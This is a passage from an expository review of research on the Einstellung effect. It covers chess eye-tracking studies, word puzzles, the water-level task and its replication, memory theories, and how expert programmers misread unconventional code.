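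The earlier experiments left open whether players who missed the shorter mate simply needed more time. These recordings suggest that extra time would have helped them less than it might seem, because they spent much of their time on the solution they already had.

### How a first idea could keep hold of attention

Bilalić and colleagues explain the result as a loop:

1. A familiar feature activates a schema, a stored pattern of knowledge about a kind of situation and what to do in it. In the chess position, an exposed king with a queen and knight ready to attack brings the smothered mate to mind.
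2. The schema directs attention to whatever is relevant to it, and away from everything else. The player looks at f7 and g8, where the knight and queen will go.
3. What the player sees there fits the schema. The knight can reach f7, the rook has to capture the queen on g8, and the mate works.
4. The fit confirms that the schema was the right one, so it stays active and the player's attention returns to the same squares.

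To the player, this feels like an open-minded search. Bilalić and colleagues consider the loop normally useful, since it lets people deal quickly with familiar situations and causes trouble only when the first idea is a poor fit.

In the manuscript of their review, Bilalić and colleagues add that people either fail to notice things that do not fit the schema or notice and discard them. An eye tracker is much better at detecting the first mistake. The opening specialists who mentioned the right plan and then dismissed it had clearly noticed it, so a recording of their eye movements might have shown them looking in all the right places.

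The eye movements are direct evidence only for the second step, and even there the direction of cause is uncertain. Players may have missed the shorter mate because they kept looking at the wrong squares, or they may have kept looking at those squares because they had only one idea. An experimenter could test this by drawing players' eyes to h6 during the search, for instance with a brief flash. If misdirected attention holds them back, more of them should then find the shorter mate. Until someone does this, the loop is plausible, but other explanations also fit the recordings.

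### When the familiar move is a blunder

The 2008 study compared players who failed on one board with players who succeeded on another. Sheridan and Reingold improved on this comparison by using positions in which the familiar move lay in one corner and the best move lay elsewhere, so they could compare players who chose different moves on the same board.

Players had up to three minutes to choose White's best move and began each problem looking at the centre of the screen. On average, the experts' eyes reached the corner with the familiar move in 0.4 seconds and the novices' in 0.7. Most players said in interviews afterwards that they had considered the familiar move first, which fits these eye movements.

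In the position where the familiar bishop move was good but a knight move was better, eight of the 17 experts and eight of the 17 novices chose the bishop move. Sheridan and Reingold divided each player's time into four equal parts and measured the share of each part that the player spent looking at the corner. That share did not clearly decline for the experts or novices who chose the bishop move, but it fell steadily for the nine experts who chose a better move. The difference between the two sets of experts was statistically significant. This is useful confirmation of the 2008 result from another laboratory, though it compares only eight players with nine.

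In the remaining three positions, the familiar move lost material or badly weakened White's position. One resembles a smothered mate. White can sacrifice a rook on g8 so that Black's own rook blocks the king's escape, but a black bishop on h5 guards f7 and stops the knight from giving mate. Every expert and most novices avoided the blunder in all three positions, and both groups gradually looked away from the corner.

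This limit on the effect matters to anyone whose job is to find flaws, because a person checking a solution needs to know whether it fails, and only sometimes whether a better one exists. On this evidence, strong players are good at abandoning a familiar solution once they discover that it fails. Here, careful attention to the familiar move would reveal the failure. A player who works through the rook sacrifice has to ask whether Black can capture the knight on f7, and the bishop on h5 can. Looking hard at the familiar solution may therefore have helped, but it would help much less with a flaw outside the sequence a person is checking.

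In the position where the bishop move was good, some players did miss a flaw. Six of the sixteen who chose the move had not ruled out that it led to mate, and one expert admitted being "actually wrong to think" that it did. These players had overlooked a defender, and falling for one of the blunders would have required the same oversight. If Sheridan and Reingold are right that a good move does not prompt players to look elsewhere, a flaw may be easiest to miss in a solution that is otherwise good. Six players are weak evidence, but the possibility matters for reviewers.

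The comparison between good moves and blunders has weaknesses. The familiar move was good in only one position, which may have differed from the other three in ways unrelated to the quality of that move. For example, its knight move may have been unusually hard to find. The fixed order also gave players time to grow suspicious, because they worked on six other problems before the first one in which the familiar move was a blunder. Sheridan and Reingold mixed in eight unrelated problems to disguise the experiment's purpose, which would have reduced suspicion but may not have removed it. A stronger test would use two versions of each position, one where the familiar move is good and one where it loses, and show them in random order.

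### Time spent looking and number of visits

Sheridan and Reingold also found that, averaged over all four positions, experts and novices spent almost the same proportion of their time looking at the corner with the familiar move. This is a problem for judging fixation by looking time alone.

| Looking at the corner with the familiar move | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Share of looking time | 62% | 63% |
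| Total time | 52.0 seconds | 51.4 seconds |
| Number of visits | 27 | 18 |
| Average length of a visit | 2.4 seconds | 3.4 seconds |

The groups look equally stuck by the first two measures, but the other two show that experts returned to the corner more often and left it sooner.

The experts differed in the same way in the position with the good bishop move. Those who found a better move made more visits to the corner than those who chose the familiar one, and the gap widened over time, even though they spent a shrinking share of their time there. Their interviews suggest a reason. One expert explained that the knight was the only white piece not taking part and that the plan was to bring it into the attack. The knight move started outside the corner but was aimed at it, so a player had to look there to judge the move.

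Researchers who measure only looking time count those glances as a failure to let go of the familiar solution. Sheridan and Reingold therefore say that looking time, the measure from the 2008 study, is not always sufficient and that researchers should also count visits to the region. Frequent short visits suggest that a person is comparing the region with other parts of the board, while a few long ones suggest that the person is absorbed in it.

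Visits can mislead too, because someone who keeps being drawn back to an old idea against their will would also make many short visits. Sheridan and Reingold's interpretation depends on interviews at the end of the session, when players had to remember what they had been thinking several problems earlier. Visits are a useful check on looking time, but interpreting either measure requires other evidence.

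### A test with anagrams

If the loop is a general feature of problem solving, it should appear outside chess. In *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving*, Ellis and Reingold (2014) looked for it in 60 undergraduates, using an expertise most adults have, familiarity with words.

Each puzzle showed three letters together in the middle of the screen and three single letters around them. Students had to make a five-letter word from the middle letters and two of the single ones, leaving out the third as a decoy. In half the puzzles the middle letters spelled a word, and in the other half they were scrambled. If the answer was TOUCH, for example, the middle letters could be CUT or TCU. Every student solved puzzles of both kinds, 72 in all, with 45 seconds for each.

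A familiar word slowed students slightly. They took an average of 15.3 seconds to solve a puzzle when the middle letters formed a word and 13.4 seconds when they did not. They solved about the same proportion of each kind, a little over half.

When the middle letters formed a word, each of the students' looks at them was shorter, and each look at a single letter was longer. The loop predicts instead that their eyes would stay on the familiar word. Ellis and Reingold suggest that a word is easy to hold in memory, which frees the eyes to look elsewhere, but hard to break up and combine with new letters. They found no bias towards looking at the familiar word, though they add that it might have occupied the students' thoughts in a way that eye movements could not reveal.

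That may be true, but it makes the loop harder to test. If looking longer at the familiar thing supports the loop, then looking away from it should count against the loop, at least as an account of where people look. The anagram results do show that familiarity can interfere with finding a solution without holding people's gaze.

They match the chess problem only loosely, however. CUT is a familiar word but does not solve the puzzle, so nobody could have settled on it and stopped looking. Ellis and Reingold also compared looks at words and scrambled letters only in puzzles that students solved. In chess, the players whose eyes stayed on the familiar move were the ones who failed, so an analysis of solved puzzles would leave out the people most likely to show the same pattern.

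People's own reports were a poor guide to how they searched. In the second half of the puzzles they solved, students looked at the decoy letter less than at the letters they needed. They did so whether they had worked the answer out step by step or felt that it had come from nowhere, as they reported for 69% of their solutions. So they had begun to focus on the right letters even when they were unaware of making progress. The Candidate Masters made the opposite mistake, believing they had moved on from the smothered mate when they had not.

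Later work has refined the method but has not returned to the effect. Reingold and Sheridan showed experts and novices six miniature chessboards and asked them to find the one where two pieces were giving check at the same time. The pieces were visible only on the board a player was looking at, so players could not use peripheral vision to gather information from the others. A similar restriction in the smothered-mate position would help establish whether players who miss the shorter mate have failed to take in its squares, although hiding parts of the board would also make the chess problem less natural.

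### Does the same loop explain other biases?

Bilalić and colleagues proposed in their 2010 review that this mechanism is the source of many cognitive biases. Their examples include people who seek evidence for what they already believe, doctors who overlook symptoms that do not fit their first diagnosis, and political experts who keep their theories after events have proved their predictions wrong. They ended the review by hoping that future work would establish whether the mechanism is the same in these cases. In 2014, Bilalić and McLeod wrote that many biases are "in fact variations" of the Einstellung effect, and added jurors and job interviewers to the examples, although the new evidence that Sheridan and Reingold had provided in the meantime was about chess.

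In each example, an idea that a person already has makes it harder to take in something else. But many processes could have that result, and some of the examples fit poorly with a loop that misdirects attention. The review cites research showing that people accept weaker evidence for their own views than for opposing ones. Those people may have read all the evidence and then judged it by different standards. The popular article describes how the French neurologist Paul Broca, who knew how to correct for body size, chose to do so when he found that French brains were smaller than German ones but not when he compared women with men.

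Biased looking cannot explain some failures of memory. People who see the names of some American states before trying to recall the rest remember fewer than people who see none, and they have nothing to look at while they recall. If "attention" also included what a person searches for in memory, the loop might cover this case. But the chess recordings measured where people looked, so they would not be direct evidence for that wider claim.

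The closest parallel is in radiology, where someone who finds one abnormality on an X-ray may miss another, an error called satisfaction of search. Bilalić and McLeod say that radiologists see the second abnormality right away when it appears alone, much as chess players find the short mate once the smothered mate is gone. Sheridan and Reingold think the same bias in attention might contribute, but note that researchers disagree about the cause. Another possible cause is that radiologists stop searching too soon, which could also be why chess players miss the short mate.

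The review's example of a playing card poses a different problem for the loop. When an experimenter briefly shows people a black three of hearts, many report an ordinary red one, even if they have a full second to look at it. An eye tracker would record that they had looked at the card, even though they got its colour wrong.

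## Why knowledge both causes the effect and protects against it

Some chess players missed the short mate because they knew the smothered mate, yet the players who found the short mate generally knew more about chess. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether knowledge usually causes the effect or protects against it. In a passage that Bilalić and colleagues quote, the psychologist Robert Sternberg wrote in 1996 that one drawback of expertise is "increased rigidity". Research on creativity supports this view. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn, for instance, observed that the people who make fundamental inventions are nearly always "very young or very new to the field". According to research on skill, experts can become rigid because practice turns a slow, deliberate procedure into a fast one that is hard to stop once it has started.

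By contrast, researchers who study experts directly tend to expect the best experts to be the least prone to fixation, because experience gives people more methods to choose from and makes them notice finer details.

### Knowledge that suggests the wrong answer

Wiley (1997), in *Negative Effects of Domain Knowledge on Creative Problem Solving*, tested whether knowing about baseball could hinder people on word puzzles. Each puzzle asks for a word that forms a familiar phrase with each of three others. For PLATE, BROKEN and REST the answer is HOME, and knowing baseball helps because the batter stands at home plate. For PLATE, BROKEN and SHOT the answer is GLASS. The words appeared one at a time, so a student could settle on HOME after PLATE and BROKEN, then find that it did not fit SHOT.

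Twenty-four students each solved ten puzzles without a baseball word, five where the baseball answer was correct, and five where it was misleading. They then took a 45-question baseball quiz, and Wiley put those who answered at least 15 questions correctly in the high-knowledge group.

| Puzzles solved | No baseball word | Baseball answer correct | Baseball answer misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low baseball knowledge | 50% | 40% | 40% |
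| High baseball knowledge | 50% | 38% | 15% |

The 15% is nine answers out of sixty, but a second experiment with 40 people gave a similar result (27% against 46%). Wiley (1998) then reported three experiments with this type of puzzle in *Expertise as mental set*.

Calling the high-knowledge students experts is an overstatement, since nobody scored above 32 on the quiz. Their knowledge also gave them no advantage when the baseball answer was correct. Every student knew the baseball terms, so perhaps they could all think of HOME, and those who knew more about baseball had more trouble letting go of that word.

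In the second experiment, half the participants first formed phrases with the misleading answers, in what was presented as a memory task. The low-knowledge participants who did this then solved 32% of the misleading puzzles, about the same as the high-knowledge group's 36%, so a few minutes of exposure had hindered them about as much as knowing the game hindered the others. The task had no significant effect on the high-knowledge group, and Wiley suggests that their knowledge was already bringing the wrong answers to mind.

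Everyone then tried the puzzles again, either immediately or after about ten minutes of other tasks. The break helped the low-knowledge group and hurt the high-knowledge group. Wiley's explanation is that the effect of recent exposure fades, while knowledge brings the wrong answer back to mind whenever the puzzle reappears. The evidence for this is weak, partly because each combination of conditions had only about five people. Also, among high-knowledge participants who had skipped the memory task, nearly all the harm was on puzzles with no baseball word, which had no baseball answer to bring back.

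In 1989, Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg tested people with more serious expertise. They changed the rules of bridge, a card game in which partners bid on how many rounds they will win, and had experts and novices play against a computer. According to Bilalić and colleagues, changes to the game's deep structure gave experts more trouble than novices, while changes to its appearance gave novices more trouble. The experts still played the modified game better than the novices. Some of their larger loss is to be expected because they had more skill to lose, so it is weaker evidence of rigidity than if the novices had beaten them.

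### Bartenders and tilted glasses

A study of people who serve drinks gave surprising evidence for rigidity. In *The Price of Expertise*, Hecht and Proffitt (1995) showed 120 people in Munich a drawing of a glass tilted by 50 degrees and asked them to draw the surface of the water, which stays level however the glass is tilted. They counted a line within five degrees of horizontal as correct. The participants formed six groups of twenty, including bartenders and Oktoberfest waitresses with at least five years in the job.

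Only 33% of the waitresses and bartenders correctly drew the liquid's surface in a tilted glass, compared with 53% of the housewives and bus drivers. Among the waitresses, those with more years of experience made larger errors (a correlation of 0.41). Hecht and Proffitt proposed that people who must not spill a drink learn to watch its surface relative to the rim of the glass, and that this habit interferes when the drawing requires them to judge the surface relative to the ground.

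Most of the occupational difference came from the men. Fifteen of the twenty bus drivers were correct, compared with eight bartenders. The women differed less, with six housewives and five waitresses correct. Two years later, *Experience and the Water-Level Task Revisited*, by Vasta and colleagues, reported the opposite in North America, where bartenders and waiting staff were more accurate than other workers. Both studies had about twenty people per group, so chance could have produced either result.

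Tenney, Rochford and colleagues (2026) repeated the Oktoberfest study with a larger sample in *A Replication Examining Occupational Experience and Performance on the Water-Level Task*. They preregistered their methods and analysed drawings by 370 people.

| Group | Correct in 1995 | People | Correct in 2026 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waitresses (1995), servers (2026) | 25% | 20 | 65% | 146 |
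| Bartenders | 40% | 20 | 43% | 54 |
| Bus drivers | 75% | 20 | 29% | 17 |
| Students | 73% | 40 | 54% | 153 |
| Housewives | 30% | 20 | – | – |

Overall, 59% of the servers and bartenders were correct, compared with 51% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average errors were almost identical, at 9.2 and 9.5 degrees. The new study had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one. It included few bus drivers and relied mainly on students for comparison, but this should not have hidden the effect, because students had also done far better than the servers and bartenders in 1995.

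Tenney and colleagues also noticed that the servers seemed less worried about spilling beer than about delivering heavy mugs quickly, which casts doubt on the proposed explanation. Psychologists still cite the 1995 study as an example of experience making people worse, but it no longer supports that claim.

### Does it matter that the task was outside their skill?

Bilalić and colleagues made a different objection to all three studies in 2008, long before the replication. They argued that the studies tested experts outside the skill they had mastered. Carrying beer is a different skill from judging angles in a drawing, bridge with new rules is a new game, and knowing baseball doesn't make someone an expert in word puzzles. On this view, the studies show that knowledge can transfer badly to a related task, but they provide little evidence of how flexible experts are at their own work.

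The objection holds against anyone who uses the word puzzles to claim that experts are rigid in general. Wiley agrees, writing that her results do not necessarily mean experts will become fixated on problems within their own fields. But the objection does not undermine the narrower finding that knowledge can bring a wrong answer to mind and make the right one harder to find.

The objection is weaker for bridge, because rules change in real jobs too. Wiley cites a 1991 study by Marchant and colleagues in which accountants read about a tax law that disallowed some standard business deductions. The expert accountants were then less likely than novices to apply the law correctly. Keeping up with tax law is part of an accountant's job, so it would be odd to say that the new law took them outside their field. If every rule change created a new field, failing to adapt to one could not count as rigidity.

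Bilalić and colleagues themselves cite a study by Lewandowsky and Kirsner of experts working within their own profession. Expert bushfire fighters made opposite predictions about how a fire would spread depending on how the researchers presented the problem, though one senior expert solved the version that confused the others. In the chess experiments, ordinary experts were also rigid when playing by the normal rules. The objection therefore rules out some poor evidence, but experts can still be inflexible when they stick to what they know.

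### Why the familiar solution arrives first

Three theories of memory explain how this happens, and they disagree about what a person stores.

According to **chunking and template theory**, chess players remember groups of pieces they have often seen together, called chunks. Some frequently used chunks grow into templates, which are larger patterns with a fixed core and slots for details that vary. Players link these patterns to moves and plans. They have seen the smothered mate in many settings and linked it to many large chunks, so almost any version of the position will bring it to mind. The shorter mate takes longer to recall because they have seen it less often and linked it to fewer patterns.

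**ACT-R**, John Anderson's theory of cognition, describes skill as a set of "productions", rules of the form "if the situation is like this, do that". A learner starts with facts, turns them into productions and combines small productions into larger ones. Productions that give good results become stronger, and when several fit a situation, the person uses the strongest. The smothered mate has worked many times, so its production is strong. Anderson (1993) argued in *Problem Solving and Learning* that a theory of problem solving needs such a measure of strength to explain why people vary and why they improve with practice.

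**Instance theory**, which Gordon Logan proposed in 1988, holds that people solve familiar problems by recalling past cases rather than by applying general rules. A person stores each solved problem as a separate case. When a similar problem appears, the stored cases race each other and a slower general method, and the first to finish supplies the answer. A solution with more stored cases is therefore more likely to win. If a player has stored 95 examples of the smothered mate and five of the shorter mate, and every case is equally likely to finish first, the smothered mate will win 95% of the time.

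In all three theories, people recall the familiar solution quickly and find it hard not to. Beda and Smith (2018), in *Chasing red herrings*, used puzzles like Wiley's, such as COTTAGE, SWISS and CAKE, whose answer is CHEESE. They used repetition to strengthen the link between the puzzle words and wrong answers such as HUT and CHOCOLATE, and people became more fixated. This result supports what the theories have in common, but it does not help to choose between them.

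### When the rarer solution comes first

The best chess players' results are harder for these theories to explain. International Masters and Grandmasters immediately saw the better, supposedly less familiar move in half of their attempts at the ordinary positions. In instance theory, a rare solution is retrieved before a common one only by luck. To be retrieved first half the time, it would need as many stored cases as the common one. ACT-R has a similar problem, since a production that has succeeded less often should be weaker.

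Template theory can explain the result more easily. As players improve, they learn to distinguish positions that look alike to weaker players and associate them with different moves. A small detail, such as the square a bishop stands on, can then lead directly to the rare move, however often the common one has worked before. Bilalić and colleagues support this with experiments in which players tried to remember positions that had been shifted across the board or mirrored. These changes affected recall, which suggests that players store the exact squares as well as the relations between the pieces.

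Template theory has only a slight advantage here. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that ACT-R could be changed to store more precise patterns, and instance theory to give more weight to the cases most similar to the current position. Either change would allow the theory to explain how a small detail can bring a rare solution to mind. They also did not measure how often each player had met the two solutions. A move that is rare for a Candidate Master may be routine for a Grandmaster. If so, all three theories would predict that the Grandmaster sees it early.

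### Recall, then a brief search

Bilalić and colleagues combine these ideas in a two-stage account. The player first recalls a solution from memory, then searches briefly for a better one by thinking of other moves and working out where they lead. Strong players have an advantage at both stages because they are more likely to recall the best solution immediately and, if they don't, more likely to find it in the search.

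The search also depends on memory. A player with only a few seconds can consider only moves that come to mind quickly, and Bilalić and colleagues think most of these are recalled too. Working through the consequences of moves matters more in slower problems, such as the one in which specialists had to return to a plan they had rejected.

A rough calculation suggests how much of the smothered-mate result a short search could explain. If a player is equally likely to find the short mate in each second of searching, the chance of finding it within *t* seconds is 1 − e^(−t/T), where *T* is the average time needed. Using the average times from the one-solution version (23, 44 and 120 seconds), the predicted success rates for a typical nine-second search are 32% for International Masters, 18% for Masters and 7% for Candidate Masters. The actual rates with the smothered mate on the board were 50%,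 18% and 0%.

So players who stopped after nine seconds might have done about as badly even if the smothered mate had not distracted them at all. However, 120 seconds is probably too long for Candidate Masters. With the 37 seconds from the eye-tracking study, two or three of the eleven Candidate Masters (22%) should succeed within nine seconds, but none did. The attention loop could explain the shortfall, though chance alone would produce it about 7% of the time.

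Stopping early is not always a mistake. Binz and Schulz's idea that people make sensible use of limited time can also be applied to the search stage: it is worth searching for a few more seconds if

*chance of finding something better × how much better it is > cost of the extra time.*

A shorter mate has no advantage in a tournament, so a player who has found the smothered mate can sensibly stop. But when the experimenters asked for the shortest win, players had to estimate the chance that a shorter mate existed and that they would find it. Knowing the smothered mate didn't help them estimate either. The experts who predicted their colleagues' results greatly overestimated how many would find the shorter mate. A player with the same confidence who searched for nine seconds without finding one would take that as good evidence that none existed. A sensible rule for stopping can therefore still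 lead to the wrong answer if the person misjudges how likely their search was to succeed.

### Which kind of expertise should help

Experience can strengthen the familiar solution, so Bilalić and colleagues oversimplify when they conclude that "The way to avoid inflexibility is not less expertise but more." Crooks and McNeil's students became less flexible the more jar problems they solved with the same formula. Someone who has spent twenty years using one method may have had similar practice.

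Saariluoma's first chess experiment is better evidence about what helps. Brief practice with one of the shorter mates was enough for players to find it, even though they had gained almost no general experience. They still missed the other short mate, so the practice had given them access to one particular alternative, with no sign of a general ability to look past familiar solutions.

To avoid the effect, people need to know the alternative well enough to think of it while the familiar solution is still available, preferably because they have learned which details mean they should use it. Just knowing that it exists is not enough. The chess experts who missed the short mate all found it once the smothered mate was no longer possible, and the accountants had just read the new tax rule.

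The water-level replication hints at the same thing. Tenney and colleagues found that people who had studied physics for longer were slightly more accurate, though this is only a weak correlation. They found no reliable link between accuracy and age, general education or experience of serving drinks.

Chess ratings cannot separate the two kinds of expertise, because stronger players usually know more patterns and also judge positions better. The Grandmasters who revived the rejected plan probably benefited from their better judgement. But in most jobs, seniority is a much poorer guide to skill than a chess rating, because it doesn't depend on continued good results. The safer prediction is that experience protects people when it has included the particular alternative they need, and that years spent using only the familiar solution will make other solutions harder to notice.

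## How experienced programmers read code through familiar patterns

A strong chess player thinks of the smothered mate on seeing a queen and knight close in on a king hemmed in by its own pieces. Experienced programmers know patterns like this too. When they see a variable set to zero just before a loop, they expect the loop to count or sum something, and it usually does.

Such expectations could make experienced programmers struggle with code that breaks the usual patterns, or overlook an error in code that seems to follow them. Psychologists have much better evidence for the first problem than for the second. The first does not imply the second, because someone can struggle with unusual code and still check ordinary code carefully.

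### Programming plans and rules of discourse

Soloway and Ehrlich (1984), in *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge*, proposed that expert programmers rely on two kinds of knowledge. Programming plans are schemas for stock pieces of code, and rules of programming discourse are conventions for writing those plans and fitting them together.

A plan has slots for the things a reader can expect to find in the code. Détienne's *Expert Programming Knowledge* (1990) describes a counter plan that includes a starting value of 0, an update that adds 1 and a loop around the update. Larger plans contain smaller ones. For example, the plan for a running total reads a number, adds it to the total and repeats until a stopping value appears, and it often includes a counter. A reader who recognizes a plan from one or two slots can predict the others without reading them closely.

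The rules of discourse are mostly unwritten, and a program can break them and still run. One is that a variable's name should reflect its function, so `max` should hold the largest value found so far. Another is to use `IF` for something that happens at most once and `WHILE` for something that may repeat. A third is to leave out code that has no use.

*Knowledge restructuring and the development of expertise in computer programming* (Davies, 1992) reprints two of Soloway and Ehrlich's programs. Each reads ten letters, keeps one in a variable called `LeastLetter` and prints it. The first program starts the variable at "z" and replaces it whenever a letter closer to "a" arrives, as the name suggests. The second starts it at "a" and replaces it whenever a letter closer to "z" arrives, so it prints the letter closest to "z", and a reader who trusts the name will misunderstand the program.

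### When code breaks the rules

*Reading A Program Is Like Reading A Story (Well, Almost)* (Soloway, Ehrlich and Gold, 1983) used a technique from research on stories to test whether programmers use plans when they read. The researchers removed one line from a program and asked participants to fill in the line that completed it most reasonably, without telling them what the program was for. Half the participants saw a conventional version and half an unconventional one. Both versions were written in Pascal and calculated the average of a series of numbers ending with 99999, which was only a signal to stop.

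The main part of the conventional version looks like this:

```
Sum := 0;
____________
REPEAT
  Read(Num);
  IF Num <> 99999 THEN
    BEGIN
      Sum := Sum + Num;
      Count := Count + 1;
    END;
UNTIL Num = 99999;
Average := Sum / Count;
```

The unconventional version has no `IF` to keep the 99999 out of the total, so it compensates in advance:

```
Sum := -99999;
____________
REPEAT
  Read(Num);
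  Sum := Sum + Num;
  Count := Count + 1;
UNTIL Num = 99999;
Average := Sum / Count;
```

The missing line is `Count := 0` in the first version and `Count := -1` in the second. Suppose the input is 4, 6 and 99999. The second program's total comes to 10, because the 99999 cancels the starting value. But its counter goes up three times when only two numbers are being averaged, so it has to start at −1. A reader who fills in the usual 0 gets an average of 3.3 instead of 5.

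Of the 47 people who saw the conventional version, 37 filled in the line correctly, compared with only three of the 44 who saw the unconventional version. One sentence in the paper reverses this result, but it contradicts the paper's own counts. The unconventional program is shorter and has fewer nested parts, so length can't explain the difference.

The three people who solved the unconventional version took 4.0 minutes on average. The 41 who got it wrong took 2.4 minutes, about as long as people took to solve the conventional version. So most readers seem to have spent little extra time on the strange starting value of `Sum`, the clue they needed.

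These "advanced" programmers were students who had finished at least two semesters of programming. The second program is also odd, and few professionals would write it. The experiment is good evidence that people complete code from familiar patterns, but the gap between 79% and 7% is weak evidence of how often doing so would mislead anyone at work.

Soloway and Ehrlich's 1984 experiment used more programs and added novices. According to Davies, the experts filled in 61% of the missing lines correctly and the novices 48%. The experts did better on the conventional programs, but the two groups did not measurably differ on the unconventional ones. Détienne adds that the experts tended to complete the unconventional programs with the line the usual plan called for. This is close to the Einstellung effect, because the experts used a familiar answer that came to mind where it did not fit.

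As with the bridge players who had to learn new rules, the experts' performance fell more than the novices' partly because it started higher. It fell to the novices' level but not below it. In a second experiment, Soloway and Ehrlich showed experts each program three times and asked them to reproduce it word for word. The experts needed fewer viewings to recall the lines that made a program conventional than to recall the corresponding lines in the unconventional version. Programming expertise therefore seems to include knowing what code normally looks like, and this knowledge helps little when the code looks different.

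Hansen, Goldstone and Lumsdaine (2013), in *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?*, asked a wider range of people, 162 in all, to predict the exact output of ten short Python programs. The participants had programmed for 6.9 years on average, but 94 had used Python for a year or less. Most took part online through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each program had two or three slightly different versions, and each participant saw one at random. Of the 1,602 answers, 1,007 were exactly right, and people with more Python experience did better.

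Experience helped people cope with some surprises but not others. One program defined three functions in one order and used them in another. This slowed beginners by about 21 seconds, but the delay shrank by about 7 seconds with each year of Python experience, so it would disappear after about three years. Another program used the plus sign to add numbers and then to join pieces of text, as in `"5" + "3"`, which gives 53. This mixture slowed people by about 3 more seconds for each year they had been programming.

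Hansen and colleagues suggest that programmers often see functions out of order in real code but rarely see the plus sign change its meaning within a few lines. If so, experience helps programmers with a surprise only when they have seen that kind before, much as chess players need to know the particular alternative. This explanation is sensible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results. They also tested many possible effects across ten programs, so one or two of the significant results may be due to chance.

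Some surprises misled experienced programmers as well as less experienced ones. One program repeated two print statements in a loop, and one version of it had two blank lines between the statements. Python ignores blank lines, but in 59% of the answers to this version, programmers treated the second statement as outside the loop, compared with 15% for the version without the blank lines. Experience made no measurable difference to how often programmers made this error.

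### How readers fill in what they expect

Détienne showed experienced programmers Pascal programs one instruction at a time. After each instruction, she asked what they had learned from it and what they thought the rest of the program would do. This let her follow their expectations as they formed, whereas missing-line experiments record only what people write at the end.

They often predicted what a program would do from a few details. They took a whole-number variable called `I` to be a counter and expected a loop. When they saw `I := 1`, they expected `I := I + 1` later. A counter followed by a loop that ran until two values matched suggested to them a search through a list. Détienne identified 269 inferences of this kind and grouped them under 47 general rules.

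Readers later remembered some of these expectations as if they had been in the code. When Détienne asked experts to recall programs they had just checked for errors, they included some details that were typical of such programs but absent from the ones they had read. They remembered a counter called `J` as `I`. One person remembered a `repeat` loop as a `while` loop, which most readers had expected at that point. Another recalled a separate subprogram for creating files, which is a normal part of a stock-management system but was not in this program.

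Several of these examples come from a single person, and they are errors of memory. The person who recalled `while` may have read `repeat` correctly and then forgotten it. A reviewer with the code on the screen can look again, but only if something prompts them to.

Experienced programmers may have less reason to read familiar code closely. Détienne describes a 1986 study by Widowski and Eyferth in which experts read ordinary programs largely by starting from their expectations, but built their understanding from the details more when the programs were unusual. The extra time experts spend on unusual code may therefore be partly useful, because reading the details is how they would catch a mistake in them.

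However, experts do not always trust the pattern. In a 1988 experiment by Détienne and Soloway, experts sometimes ran a program in their heads with actual numbers to see whether its parts would interfere with one another. They did this with both conventional and unconventional programs, typically ones that calculate an average. Détienne and Soloway concluded that the experts knew from experience that a counter in a loop can cause unexpected problems.

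Experts also differ in how much they check. *Mental Representations of Programs by Novices and Experts* (Fix, Wiedenbeck and Scholtz, 1993) cites research by Nancy Pennington in which the most skilled experts tied their guesses about a program's function to specific lines of code. Some less skilled experts made many guesses from clues such as variable names and never worked out what the code did. A misleading name should cause more trouble for people who rely on such clues, though this is an inference from how they read, not a count of missed errors.

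### Do experts overlook how code works?

Another possibility is that experts grasp what a program is for so readily that they pay less attention to how it works. In *Knowledge Structures of Computer Programmers*, Adelson (1981) showed five novices and five experts sixteen lines of code from three programs, in random order, and asked them to recall as many lines as they could. Novices grouped the lines by type of statement, while experts grouped them by program and recalled each program's lines in the order they would run.

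She then tested how well participants understood whole programs. This appears to be an early report of the experiment she published in 1984. Participants first saw a flowchart that described either what a program did or how it did it, and then saw the program with a question. In Davies's example, the program builds a grid 40 characters wide and 20 rows high and fills its edges with the letter b. A question about what it does is whether the grid is wider than it is long, and one about how it works is which edge it fills first.

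When the flowchart didn't match the question, experts were faster than novices at answering what a program did, but slower at answering how it worked. Adelson found the same pattern in their errors, including when participants had seen only the code and no flowchart. When the flowchart matched the question, experts and novices were equally fast on both kinds of question. Experts could evidently work out how a program worked when something directed them to, but they seem not to have done so by default.

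Adelson's questions all tested whether people understood a program, and none asked them to find a mistake in one. If her result were generally true, it would be worrying, because many errors are in how code works. A reader who has correctly understood that a program draws a border may never notice that it draws one side twice.

Fix and colleagues' results also make the finding hard to generalize. They gave a 135-line program to 20 professionals and 20 students who had recently completed a first course in Pascal. The participants studied the program for 15 minutes, then answered questions without it.

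| What participants had to do | Maximum | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the program's main goals | 7 | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| Explain how two procedures achieved their goals | 4 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| Label simple code patterns | 4 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Label more complex code patterns | 4 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| Match variables to the procedures that used them | 10 | 1.7 | 5.6 |

The professionals' advantage was clearest in complex patterns and in details, including how the code worked. The two groups did not differ significantly in describing the program's overall goals, where Adelson's result would suggest the largest gap. One likely reason is that Fix and colleagues told everyone to study the program in detail. Their program was also fairly long, and novices who can trace a short program line by line may lose track of a longer one. Experts therefore do not generally ignore how code works,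 although they may skip details when a program is short and its purpose is obvious.

### Do they miss errors in ordinary-looking code?

The most direct evidence comes from a debugging experiment that Détienne ran in 1984. Experts looked for errors in a program that someone else had written. In some places they strongly expected one value, but the code contained a different, incorrect one. They had trouble finding these errors because they did not check whether the expected value was there.

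This is the failure that matters to a reviewer, but in her later summary Détienne does not report how many experts missed errors or how many errors they missed. She also does not compare them with novices, or with experts who saw the same errors in less familiar code. Without such comparisons, we cannot rule out that the errors were simply hard to find. She thinks the problem is more likely when programmers read their own code, because they have strong expectations about what they wrote.

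Some participants made a similar mistake when reading one of Hansen and colleagues' programs. The program takes two lists, selects the numbers in each that fall within a certain range and prints the selections. It then prints the numbers that the two original lists have in common. The correct last line is `[8, 9, 0]`, but 22% of participants wrote `[8]`, which is what the program would print if it compared the selections instead. One of them said afterwards that comparing the selections had seemed like the natural next step.

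The odds of this error rose by a factor of about 1.44 with each year of Python experience. Hansen and colleagues call the effect significant, though they print the threshold as p < 0.5, presumably a typo for 0.05. These readers did not miss a bug, but if the programmer had meant to compare the selections, the code would have been wrong and the same misreading would have hidden the error. Both versions of the program used the original lists, so the study did not test a version whose last step matched what readers expected.

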